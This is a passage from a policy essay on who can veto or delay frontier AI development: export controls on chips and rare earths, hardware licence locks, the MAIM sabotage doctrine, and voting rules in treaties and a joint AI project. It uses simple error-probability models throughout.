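Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued that the controls had "largely backfired" (BGR, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Claims The Company Now Has 'Zero Percent'*). ASML makes a similar case against the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress that would extend the restrictions to more DUV machines and to repairs of machines already in China. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said the law would speed up China's work on competing technology (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*).

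Both companies lose sales because of the controls, and ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026. Their argument still deserves some weight, because a blocked buyer has a strong reason to look for another source. Beijing has refused to let in chips that Chinese companies wanted, which suggests that it is serious about finding one. But China would probably have built up its chip industry anyway, and a control can be useful even if it lasts only a few years.

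The MATCH Act also shows why a shared embargo is hard to arrange. It would give allies 150 days to adopt matching rules, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026). IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the Dutch government rejected the proposal, citing its sovereignty and the economic risks for ASML. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop the bill from passing and said the Netherlands would consider countermeasures if it did, according to Ma's *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (2026).

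If only the Netherlands can stop ASML's sales, it can veto the embargo and therefore veto restraint of AI development. The bill is meant to get around that veto by having Washington impose its own restrictions on any ally that refuses.

### China's controls on rare earths

China has similar power over rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in, among other things, strong magnets for chipmaking equipment. It refines more than 90% of the world's supply. In October 2025 it announced controls on five more of these metals and, for the first time, on products that foreign companies make with Chinese rare earths. Under the rules, China would review exports case by case if they were for making advanced chips or for AI research with possible military uses.

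China suspended these controls for a year after trade talks with Washington. On November 9, 2026, a day before the suspension was due to end, China extended it to January 10, 2027. Older rules, in force since April 2025, still require exporters to get a licence for each sale of seven other rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

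China has also suspended a separate ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, metals that chipmakers use. The suspension lasts until January 27, 2027, but China still forbids sales to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

China has never applied the October controls in full, so nobody knows how badly they would hurt chipmakers. They may hold stocks, and they use so little of these metals that they could outbid carmakers for whatever other countries produced. But a company with only one supplier of a particular magnet could be in trouble within months, even if the magnet is a tiny part of its costs.

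### Why nobody has used this power against everyone

The purpose of the American rules is to stay ahead of China, and a general halt would give up that lead. The licence requirement for the five additional countries exempts many shipments to companies headquartered in the United States, whereas a government that thought new AI chips were too dangerous for the world would restrict its own companies too. In announcing the rule, BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, said it was "committed to promoting the global adoption of American technology".

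American officials may believe that the world is safer if the United States leads in AI, which would be a judgement about the common good. But they would choose much the same rules if they only wanted their country to win, so the rules are poor evidence that they believe this.

The terms of a block can help to show whether the blocker is concerned about danger or is bargaining. Washington set security conditions on H200 sales that could make those sales less dangerous, but it also charged a 25% tariff, which does not make the chips less useful to the Chinese army. Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) reports that Beijing extended its suspension while negotiating a wider trade deal. China has behaved more like a hold-out, because if rare-earth exports were dangerous in themselves, progress in trade talks would not make them safer.

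Suppliers also have a lot to lose. TSMC expected its revenue to grow by 44% in 2026. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company was becoming more open about its bargaining power over customers. TSMC can use that power to get better terms, but refusing to sell to anybody would destroy most of its business. If Taiwan's government blocked sales, it would risk the island's largest company and its relations with the United States, which it depends on for weapons. The Netherlands and South Korea also rely on American protection.

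A government might accept these costs and impose a general halt if it became convinced that the next generation of AI would kill everyone. But the costs would deter it from acting on a lesser danger, so those who control the chip supply are more likely to wrongly allow AI development than to wrongly block it.

### Refusing a data centre

Towns can refuse permission for a data centre, and electricity companies can refuse to connect one, but this usually blocks only the site and not the project, because the developer can build elsewhere. If ten suitable towns each independently have a 70% chance of refusing, there is a 97% chance that at least one agrees. The most willing town then decides whether the project goes ahead, as in the action form of the curse.

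Data centres are already spread widely. Epoch AI tracks 86 sites that hold only an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. Refusals can still cause delay and expense, and they would matter more if a country banned new sites or ran short of electricity nationwide.

### Chips that need approval to run

Existing controls apply when someone sells a chip, but a chip could also require permission each time someone uses it. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed in 2024 that large training runs might need the consent of several parties, through digital keys built into the hardware. Each party would sign a licence with a secret key, and the chip would run at full power only if it found enough valid signatures. The licence could expire after a certain time or amount of computation.

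The number of signatures required could be anything from one to all of them. Suppose seven governments hold keys and each independently misjudges a training run 15.9% of the time, as in the earlier examples.

| Signatures needed | Good runs blocked | Bad runs let through |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 5 of 7 | 8.5% | 0.16% |
| 6 of 7 | 30.8% | 0.01% |
| 7 of 7 | 70.2% | 0.0003% |

A five-signature rule blocks seven more of every hundred good runs than a four-signature rule, but makes a bad run about nine times less likely to get through. A rule requiring all seven signatures blocks most good runs, and would be worthwhile only if a bad run could be catastrophic.

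A lock also treats a government that doesn't answer as if it had refused. If each government has a further 5% chance of not answering, because of a lost key, a cyberattack or a political crisis, the share of good runs blocked rises from 70% to 79% when all seven must sign. When only five need to sign, it rises from 8.5% to 15%. The designers could reduce this risk by giving each government a spare key, but that would increase the risk of theft.

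Repeated votes make it easier for a good project to start, since it has to pass only one of them, but a training run whose licence expires every month has to pass them all to continue. If the governments judged the run afresh each month, a good six-month run would have a 41% chance of at least one interruption with five signatures required, and over 99.9% with seven. Real governments would change their minds less often, so these figures are too high, but the difference between them supports a stricter rule for starting a run than for continuing it. The looser rule would need an exception for new evidence of danger.

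Such a system would not control the chips that people already own. If every new chip had a lock and the world's computing power kept growing at 2.5 times a year, locked chips would provide 60% of the total after one year and 84% after two. The remaining 16% would come from the original chips, which would still provide as much computing power as the whole world had at the start. Huawei could also keep making chips without locks unless China joined the scheme, and owners of locked chips would have years to look for a way to break the locks.

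## Does the threat of sabotage give states a veto over each other's AI projects?

The threat of sabotage lets a few powerful states delay each other's AI projects, but this veto is weak and dangerous because the victim can rebuild, hide its work or strike back. Still, sabotage doesn't need the owner's consent, unlike a chip lock, and some strategists think states already face this threat.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

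Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) named this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time. Under MAIM, rivals answer any state's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" with "preventive sabotage". They might begin with covert interference or cyberattacks and, as a last resort, strike data centres.

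The three authors present this as the default, even if nobody planned it. A state that alone controlled superintelligence might dominate all the others, and if it lost control of the system, everyone's survival would be at risk. Its rivals therefore have a reason to act before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that powerful states also have the means. Frontier AI needs huge data centres that are hard to conceal, most developers have weak security, and intelligence agencies already spy on foreign technology.

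They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research fully autonomously and design their own successors. This might turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one.

The name MAIM imitates mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each side could answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own. But that threat punishes an attack after it has happened, whereas MAIM stops a project before it is finished. This makes MAIM a veto, and if several states can each disable a project, the most alarmed one decides. (If the attack itself counts as the project, this is the action form, with the same result.)

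### Does every nuclear power have a veto?

A member of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, wrote in an online discussion that at the very least "every nuclear-armed country has a veto". Nine countries have nuclear weapons, so a project in one of them would face eight foreign countries that might have a veto. If all eight could block the project without losing anything by doing so, and made independent errors of the usual size, they would mistakenly block 75% of projects worth 1.

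If sabotage always worked, China and the United States could each veto the whole field by disabling the other's projects and closing their own laboratories. In practice, a state would rather disable its rival's project and keep its own. *Against racing to AGI*, a 2025 paper, nevertheless expects mutual deterrence to slow both sides, since a state that races ahead invites sabotage. It also warns that if projects became very resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattack, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

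A state can own nuclear weapons without having a usable veto. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A state that used them would risk its own destruction. The number of states with a usable veto is therefore probably much smaller than eight, and depends on how much each state is willing to risk.

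### Poor monitoring

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes two kinds of mistake that spies can make. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it was close to superintelligence, when it was only preparing a national cloud computing service. They might also miss a better algorithm that didn't need an unusual number of chips. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model that had cost much less to develop than American ones.

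The bell-curve model can show how these mistakes add up. Suppose a harmless project has a value of 1 and a dangerous one −3. An attack has a value of −2, because it might start a war, so a state attacks only if it estimates the project's value at less than −2. The errors in these estimates have a standard deviation of 1 with good monitoring and 2 with poor monitoring.

| Rivals able to attack | Monitoring | Harmless projects attacked | Dangerous projects left alone |
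|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | 0.1% | 15.9% |
| 1 | Poor | 6.7% | 30.9% |
| 8 | Good | 1.1% | under 0.0001% |
| 8 | Poor | 42.5% | 0.008% |

When monitoring is good, the downsides of attacking deter most attacks on harmless projects. With poor monitoring and eight willing rivals, a harmless project has a 42.5% chance of being attacked. With poor monitoring and only one rival, nearly a third of dangerous projects continue.

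These figures are for a single judgement, but rivals would judge a project that lasts for years many times. If one rival reviewed a harmless project every three months for five years, forming a fresh estimate each time, the chance of at least one attack would be 2.7% with good monitoring and 75% with poor monitoring. Real agencies don't start afresh every three months, so the 75% figure is too high. Still, states would have to avoid false alarms for as long as they relied on MAIM.

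A careful government would trust a poor source less and wait for better evidence, but a frightened one might attack sooner because it thinks missing a real threat would be fatal. AI Frontiers describes how this could spiral, with each side wanting to attack first because it expects to be attacked if it seems close to superintelligence. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a commentary from the American research institute RAND, warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

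A state could correct for the curse by asking why the other seven had not attacked, but their restraint would be poor evidence that a project was safe. They might fear retaliation, or hope that another state would take the risk of stopping it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor monitoring makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They want states to open their data centres to inspection and to start with mild responses that leave time to negotiate. Both measures would reduce the errors in the table. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that this is circular, because states are supposed to secure inspections by threatening sabotage, but the threat isn't credible until they can see when a rival has crossed the line.

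### Vague red lines

The states also have to agree on what would justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually. A developer could advance in small steps, none of which looks serious enough to justify a war. Even the full automation of AI research may happen gradually, as systems take over more of the work.

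Vague lines can also make states block too much. Suppose each rival has a secret line on a scale of AI ability, equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 100, and would attack a developer that reached it. One rival's line is at 75 on average, but the lowest of eight rivals' lines is at about 56. A developer who wanted to be safe would have to stop near 50, even though seven of the eight might have been happy for it to continue.

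Hendrycks and Khoja think some ambiguity is useful. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test exactly where that line is. The comparison only partly supports them, because a state loses little by leaving another country's power grid alone, while staying far below any level of AI development that might provoke sabotage could mean giving up useful medicines and a great deal of income.

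A clear line might have to come much earlier. MIRI suggests setting it at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Rivals can observe these more easily than the abilities of a finished model. An earlier line would reduce mistakes caused by poor monitoring but, as MIRI acknowledges, it would also delay harmless uses of AI.

Whether states can veto a project through sabotage also depends on how quickly an intelligence recursion would produce superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that it would take months or years, which would leave rivals time to respond. If it took days or weeks, as some critics think possible, rivals that waited until the recursion began would be too late to stop it.

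### Fear of losing power

The unilateralist's curse assumes that the actors share a goal, but only one of the two fears that might lead states to sabotage fits that assumption. Superintelligence that escaped human control would threaten every state, so one state's confidence that a project is safe should reassure the others. But if the project's owner kept control and used the system to dominate its rivals, the owner would gain what they lost. Its approval of the project would then not reassure them, and they would have reason to attack even if they had perfect information about the project.

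The most alarmed state may therefore be the one with the most to lose, rather than the one that happened to make the largest error. Delaney (2025) thinks in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage foreign projects, because it can't otherwise compete in AI. Better monitoring might make such a state more likely to attack if it showed that a rival was about to succeed.

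An ally's objection to an AI project would be better evidence of a common danger than a rival's. An ally has less reason to fear the project owner's power but would suffer as much as anyone if the owner lost control of the AI. Hendrycks and Khoja expect even allies to be gravely concerned about an intelligence recursion for this reason.

It is also unclear whether governments feel either fear strongly enough to act on it. According to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts see AI as a gradual competition in which putting it to use matters as much as having the best model. If those reports are right, Beijing would have little reason to risk a war over one American project.

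### Can a saboteur be deterred?

A state that attacks before anyone has superintelligence faces a rival that can still fight back. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US nuclear policy, under which the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a first strike is worthwhile in a nuclear standoff. A state gains *V* if the strike succeeds, which has probability *π*, and suffers damage *D* if it fails. It also pays a cost *I* either way. It should strike only if:

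*V* > (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

If *I* is negligible and the strike has a 10% chance of success, the gain must be more than nine times the damage. The paper argues that no similar threat restrains a race to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work), because the winner would leave the loser unable to retaliate.

That helps explain why a state might want to sabotage its rival early, but the formula also applies to the sabotage. An attack with a 90% chance of stopping the project and a 10% chance of starting a war instead would be worthwhile only if the project was more than a ninth as bad as the war. If the two outcomes were equally likely, the project would have to be worse than the war. A government might accept a 10% risk of war to prevent what it saw as its own destruction, but a lesser danger would rarely justify a 50% risk.

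Delaney notes that attacks on American AI would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that an AI race makes such a war more likely. During a war, a state might attack data centres as one military target among many, without judging whether the AI in them was dangerous.

### Sabotage may only delay a project

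A saboteur who accepts the risk of war may still fail to stop the project. MIRI points out that developers watch a model closely during training and can return to an earlier copy if something goes wrong. They can also repair or replace damaged equipment. In two tabletop exercises about superintelligence, players representing the United States and China have commonly sabotaged each other's projects. This slowed both sides, but David Abecassis, who described the exercises in an essay, had not yet seen it halt development in any game. A few games are weak evidence about real governments, but they show that players may struggle to stop AI development even with broad freedom to attack.

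Delay may not deter a state from trying, either. Rehman and colleagues observe that a state that gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. If superintelligence would be worth ten times what a state spends trying to build it, and a failed attempt loses only that spending, the attempt is worthwhile unless sabotage has at least a 90% chance of success. To deter a determined state, its rivals would have to threaten something worse than losing the project, such as attacks on its wider economy, which would make a major war more likely.

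Projects may also become harder to find. Developers could spread training across many sites or move it underground, and better algorithms could reduce the computing power they need. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that such protection would take a lot of time and effort and make developers less competitive, which would slow the race. They also argue that a state that refused all inspection and hid its work would reveal its intentions. This revelation might justify a stronger response, but it wouldn't help anyone find the hidden computers.

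Delaney's estimates imply about a 25% chance that MAIM works as proposed. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. In that case, he gives a 60% chance that China would attack and delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The same estimates imply about a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States doesn't back down. These are one analyst's guesses, but they show that a failed veto could be much worse than having no veto.

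### Undoing another country's cooling

Climate policy is a milder case in which states can block one another. A country that disliked another's attempt to cool the planet could respond with counter-geoengineering, such as releasing particles that absorb sunlight and warm the planet again. Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020), in *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, tested this with 144 students in Bologna, without telling them that the experiment was about the climate.

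The students played in teams of two. In the main part of the experiment, six teams shared one "planet" for fifteen rounds. Two teams did best if total cooling was 2 units, two if it was 6, and two if it was 10. Each team had 150 points per round. It lost 4 points for every unit of cooling it produced and 10 for every unit by which the total missed its target. In half the sessions, teams could also spend points to produce warming, which cancelled other teams' cooling.

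| Result with six teams | Cooling only | Cooling and warming |
|---|---|---|
| Average total cooling (best for the group: 6) | 9.8 | 5.97 |
| Group's earnings, as a share of the best possible | 82% | 34% |
| Average earnings of teams that wanted 2 | 70 | 33 |
| Average earnings of teams that wanted 6 | 109 | 67 |
| Average earnings of teams that wanted 10 | 115 | 23 |

When teams could only cool, those that wanted the most cooling imposed it on everyone. Letting teams undo cooling brought the average almost exactly to the best level, but made all three kinds of team poorer, including those that wanted the least cooling. Total cooling was exactly 6 in only 4.4% of rounds, zero or below in about 23%, and 15 or above in about 16%.

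Teams lost 22% of the best possible earnings by paying to cancel one another's efforts, and another 44% to wild swings in total cooling, which the researchers' theory had not predicted. The researchers suggest that teams avoided extreme moves to prevent escalation, which made their choices harder for the others to predict. The swings cost much less when only two teams played.

The experiment doesn't test the curse, because the teams disagreed about what they wanted and not about the facts. Every team knew the rules and the others' targets. No team had a true veto either, because others could always add more cooling. The game is therefore more like sabotage that a rival can repair than a vote in the Security Council. The result suggests that states that could repeatedly damage each other's AI projects might do a lot of harm even if, on average, they slowed development to a sensible pace. But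 it may not apply to governments, because they can talk to one another and the teams couldn't.

### Should AI projects be easy to sabotage?

Supporters of MAIM want data centres to remain vulnerable, since a state that fortifies its own removes its rivals' veto. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Many of their critics want AI projects protected instead. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's projects, and that the United States disperse, hide and defend its own. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small and uneven steps, so no single moment would justify a preventive war.

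*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends more resilient AI infrastructure and new defences against an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy doesn't try to slow AI development. It would protect good projects from mistaken attacks, but would protect dangerous ones equally well. If several states could each build superintelligence in facilities protected from attack, the most optimistic of them would decide when to start.

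Whether a state should threaten sabotage depends partly on how likely an uncontrolled race is to end in disaster. Delaney argues that if making superintelligence safe is nearly impossible without a long pause, forcing a rival to slow down could be worth some risk of escalation. If nuclear war is the greater danger, states should avoid threatening each other's data centres. He recommends research on verification in either case, because states that can check each other's AI work have less reason to attack on suspicion alone and could enforce an agreed halt.

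## Who would hold a veto under an AI treaty or a joint AI project?

If every state had to agree before a treaty banning AI development could be adopted or lifted, the state least worried about AI could block the ban, and the most worried state could keep an existing one in place. A joint AI project could avoid giving any single member a veto, as an international satellite organisation did in the 1970s.

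Suppose five states judge whether a new kind of AI would do more good than harm, and each has the usual 15.9% chance of being wrong.

| Rule | Harmful AI goes ahead | Beneficial AI blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Legal unless all five vote for a ban | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| Legal unless at least four vote for a ban | 18.1% | 0.3% |
| Simple majority | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Illegal unless at least four approve | 0.3% | 18.1% |
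| Illegal unless all five approve | 0.01% | 57.8% |

Whether AI starts out legal or illegal makes no difference under simple majority, but it matters a great deal under unanimity, because any one state can block a change. States that disagree about how dangerous AI is may therefore care a lot about whether they vote on banning it or on allowing it.

### The nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions. By September 2026, 188 states had signed it and 179 had ratified it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. It is still not in force because all 44 named states with nuclear reactors must ratify it first.

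The CTBT Article XIV Conference's *Draft Final Declaration and Measures to Promote the Entry into Force* (2025) lists 35 ratifications among the 44 required. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023. Any one of these nine states could keep the treaty out of force, even if the other eight ratified.

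A rule like this can defeat even a very popular treaty. If each of the 44 states independently had a 95% chance of ratifying, there would be only a 10% chance that all of them did. For the treaty to have an even chance of passing, each state would need a 98.4% chance of ratifying.

Honest error explains only part of the failure of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. When the US Senate rejected it in 1999, opponents argued that it would make the American arsenal harder to modernise and that other countries could cheat undetected. The first objection was about national advantage, while the second was a factual claim, and better monitoring could have changed an honest senator's mind.

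Most states have stopped testing anyway. The Arms Control Association points out that India, Israel and Pakistan observe moratoriums, and only North Korea has tested a nuclear weapon this century, most recently in 2017. But because the holdouts have kept the treaty from entering into force, inspectors can't visit suspected test sites. A moratorium is also easy to abandon. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered new nuclear tests, although his energy secretary denied any such plan and no test had taken place eleven months later.

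Supporters of the treaty had already got around one veto. They negotiated it in the Conference on Disarmament, which decides by consensus, and the talks there ended in August 1996 without unanimity. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts that the UN General Assembly then adopted the treaty by a vote. But the text still required all 44 ratifications, so any one of those 44 states could keep the treaty from entering into force.

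If the treaty ever takes effect, it will create the opposite veto, by letting the state most worried about nuclear explosions keep the ban in place. Ten years later, any party could ask a review conference to allow "peaceful" nuclear explosions, for instance to dig canals, but a single objection would block the request. Even if nobody objected, the parties would have to amend the treaty, and one negative vote would defeat the amendment.

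### The 2026 talks on autonomous weapons

Countries that want a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, have faced a similar obstacle. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has 128 parties and decides by consensus. Before its review conference in Geneva in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating binding rules. On the opening day, Le Poidevin (2026) reported that the US and Russia looked set to resist the proposal, in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*.

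The conference ended on November 21 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. It gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The states will decide later whether that instrument should be binding.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text weakened during the last night. Under the draft at around two in the morning, states would still "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions were gone. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and some of his information comes from delegates who spoke to him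 outside a closed meeting, but the final wording agrees with his account.

A three-quarters voting rule might have produced a different result. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* announced the campaign's count of supporters. Three quarters of the convention's 128 parties is 96, so the 98 states would have been just enough if they all belonged to the convention and voted for negotiations. That is uncertain, because Jurist describes them as states that support binding rules or are open to them.

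Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. A government could sincerely hold either view, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) notes that both countries are leading developers of these weapons and want fewer limits on building them. Under the curse, a veto holder should ask what other states' support for binding rules implies about its own judgement, and these two countries had little reason to do so. The experts must also work by consensus, so either country can block binding rules again in 2028.

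### The law of the least ambitious programme

In 1980, the political scientist Arild Underdal named this pattern the law of the least ambitious programme. It holds that when an agreement needs everyone's consent, states will do only as much as "the least enthusiastic party" accepts. Hovi and Sprinz explain in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* that the law assumes states decide unanimously, choose rationally by looking at the consequences, and care only about their own gains and losses.

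The third assumption distinguishes Underdal's law from the unilateralist's curse, because the reluctant state may have judged everything correctly but have more to lose. In that case, better evidence about the dangers of AI would help only if it showed that the reluctant state was in danger too.

In 1998 Underdal added that only pivotal states, those an agreement can't do without, have a veto in practice. This is the same idea as a real veto. Even a superpower may not be pivotal, since the Kyoto Protocol on climate change took effect although the United States repudiated it. Egypt isn't pivotal to a halt in nuclear testing, because it has no nuclear weapons and the nuclear powers could agree to stop without it. Egypt can keep the test-ban treaty out of force only because the negotiators put it on the list of states that must ratify.

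A ban on superintelligence would need both the United States and China, since either could continue developing it alone. Most other governments could do little to undermine a ban, but each would hold a veto over a treaty that required every government to ratify it.

Hovi and Sprinz also found that the law can reverse after states reach an agreement. When the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq in 1990, any permanent member could have prevented them, so their adoption depended on the permanent member that favored them least. Lifting them later required nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto, so the permanent member that favored them most could keep them in place.

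The order of voting can also matter. Suppose two states must both agree on an AI treaty. One prefers a strict treaty and the other a mild one, but each would accept either rather than have none. If they vote on the strict treaty first, the state that prefers the mild one can reject it, knowing that the other will then accept the mild one. If they vote on the mild treaty first, the other state can reject it for the same reason, and the strict treaty wins. The least ambitious option therefore wins under only one of the two orders, so whoever sets the agenda has a good deal of power.

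### Who could lift a ban on superintelligence?

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. It says the ban should stay in place at least until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Because both conditions must hold, either scientists or the public could keep the ban in place.

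The statement is a short public appeal and doesn't specify how many scientists make a broad consensus. That threshold could determine whether a safe system is approved. If 1,000 scientists assess a safe system, and each independently has an 84.1% chance of recognising that it is safe, about 841 will approve it. The system will almost certainly pass if broad consensus means 80%, but almost certainly fail if it means 90%, even if the scientists vote repeatedly. If they are equally accurate about an unsafe system, only about 159 will approve it, and it will fail under either threshold. Almost all the extra systems blocked by the stricter threshold would therefore be safe.

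Even 95% agreement among scientists may mean little if they all rely on the same flawed safety test. Requiring several independent kinds of evidence would be a better way to make the condition stricter.

If public buy-in is required, who holds a veto depends on which public has to approve. A worldwide poll would give no country a veto, but if every country's population had to approve separately, the most worried population would decide for all the others.

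MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), is much more detailed. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the computing power developers may use for training, tracks AI chips and forbids research that leads towards superintelligence. The halt would last until AI development could proceed without catastrophic risks, which in the draft include extinction, misuse and geopolitical instability.

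MIRI's condition is broader than the statement's scientific one. Scientists might agree that a system was controllable while governments still feared what its owner would do with it. That fear could be a reason to continue the halt under MIRI's condition, but under the statement it would matter only if it reduced public support. Development literally "without" these risks may never be possible, and a state that wanted to keep the ban could always point to some remaining danger.

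If lifting the halt required both leading powers, the United States and China, to agree, the more worried one could refuse, but the other could then leave the agreement. If either left, the other would be unlikely to hold back for long, so the halt would need both countries' continued consent.

The test-ban treaty lets a party withdraw on six months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. A government that believed superintelligence would bring it enormous power might easily use a similar clause to leave an AI treaty. Its rivals could discourage it from leaving, for example by refusing to sell it chips or by threatening sabotage, but their veto over lifting the ban would depend on how well those measures deterred it.

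*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, instead proposes prohibiting superintelligence for about 20 years. During that term, a state that wanted to keep the ban could refuse to end it early, but once the term expired, a state that wanted to end the ban could block its renewal if renewal needed everyone's consent.

### Voting in a joint AI project

States might also build advanced AI together. William MacAskill and colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, have proposed Intelsat as a model. Intelsat was founded in 1964 as an international organisation to build and run a communications satellite network. Its members voted roughly in proportion to their investment.

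At first Intelsat's American member, the company Comsat, had about 61% of the votes. Intelsat's interim agreement required important decisions to have at least 12.5 percentage points more support than the largest member's vote. Comsat could therefore block any important decision alone, but it needed some partners to pass one. No other member could block an important decision alone.

The permanent agreement, in force from 1973, formally removed the American veto. The board of governors could approve a substantive decision with the support of either at least four governors holding two thirds of the weighted votes, or all but three of the governors, whatever their share of the votes. No governor could cast more than 40% of the total, which was enough to block approval by the first route but not the second.

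Suppose nine countries share an AI project. The largest pays for 52% of it, and the other eight pay 6% each. The 1973 rule would cap the largest member's vote at 40% and raise the others' to 7.5% each. As before, every member has a 15.9% chance of misjudging whether to go ahead with a new model.

| Voting rule | Who can block alone | Good models blocked | Bad models let through |
|---|---|---|---|
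| Simple majority of weighted votes | The largest member | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Two thirds of weighted votes | The largest member | 15.9% | 1.9% |
| Intelsat's 1973 rule | Nobody | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Unanimity | Every member | 78.9% | under 0.0001% |

Under simple majority, the largest member decides alone. A two-thirds rule requires it to get the support of three other members. Good models almost always have that much support, so the rule blocks few additional good models, but it stops most of the bad ones that the largest member would have approved.

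The 1973 rule does better still in theory, but the largest member might refuse to join on those terms, since six of its partners could overrule it. That member could also keep a veto in practice, as could any other member able to switch off the project's computers. If the project ran in American data centres, for example, the US government could stop it whatever the board decided.

The effect of a veto depends on what happens when a vote fails. If the project continues unless two thirds vote to pause it, the largest member can block a pause, whereas if each new stage of training needs a two-thirds vote, that member can block the next stage. A project meant to be cautious should therefore stop by default at the points where it becomes more dangerous. Even then, a failed vote would stop only the joint project, unless the members had also agreed not to build similar systems at home.

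### Why unanimity causes delay

Requiring everyone's consent can delay an agreement even when every state would gain from reaching it immediately. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) models three or more players dividing a fixed gain that loses value over time. At the start of each round, a player can announce that she will reject any offer below a certain share, and each announcement binds her with a known probability. A randomly chosen player then proposes a division, and the others vote on it.

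A government can make such an announcement credible by promising its voters not to give way, or by sending a negotiator with no authority to compromise. Under unanimity, an aggressive demand often works, because the others must meet it or go without a deal. But if too many players make such demands and can't back down, the demands add up to more than there is to share, and everyone has to wait for another round.

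Miettinen and Vanberg prove that an equilibrium with wasteful delay always exists under unanimity, and that the delay gets worse as the group grows. If the rule requires even one vote fewer, every equilibrium of their model produces immediate agreement. The proposer can then leave out whoever demands most, so players lower their demands to avoid being excluded.

The model leaves out two things that matter for AI. It assumes that an excluded player loses only her share of the gain, whereas a state outside an AI agreement might keep building, or suffer harm from what the others build. It also assumes that an early agreement is always best. Miettinen and Vanberg cite work by Eraslan and Merlo on cases where waiting would increase the gain, but a majority may settle too early because the proposer can buy enough votes for a poor deal today. A majority of AI developers could likewise split the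 profits from a system that another year of safety research would have made much better.

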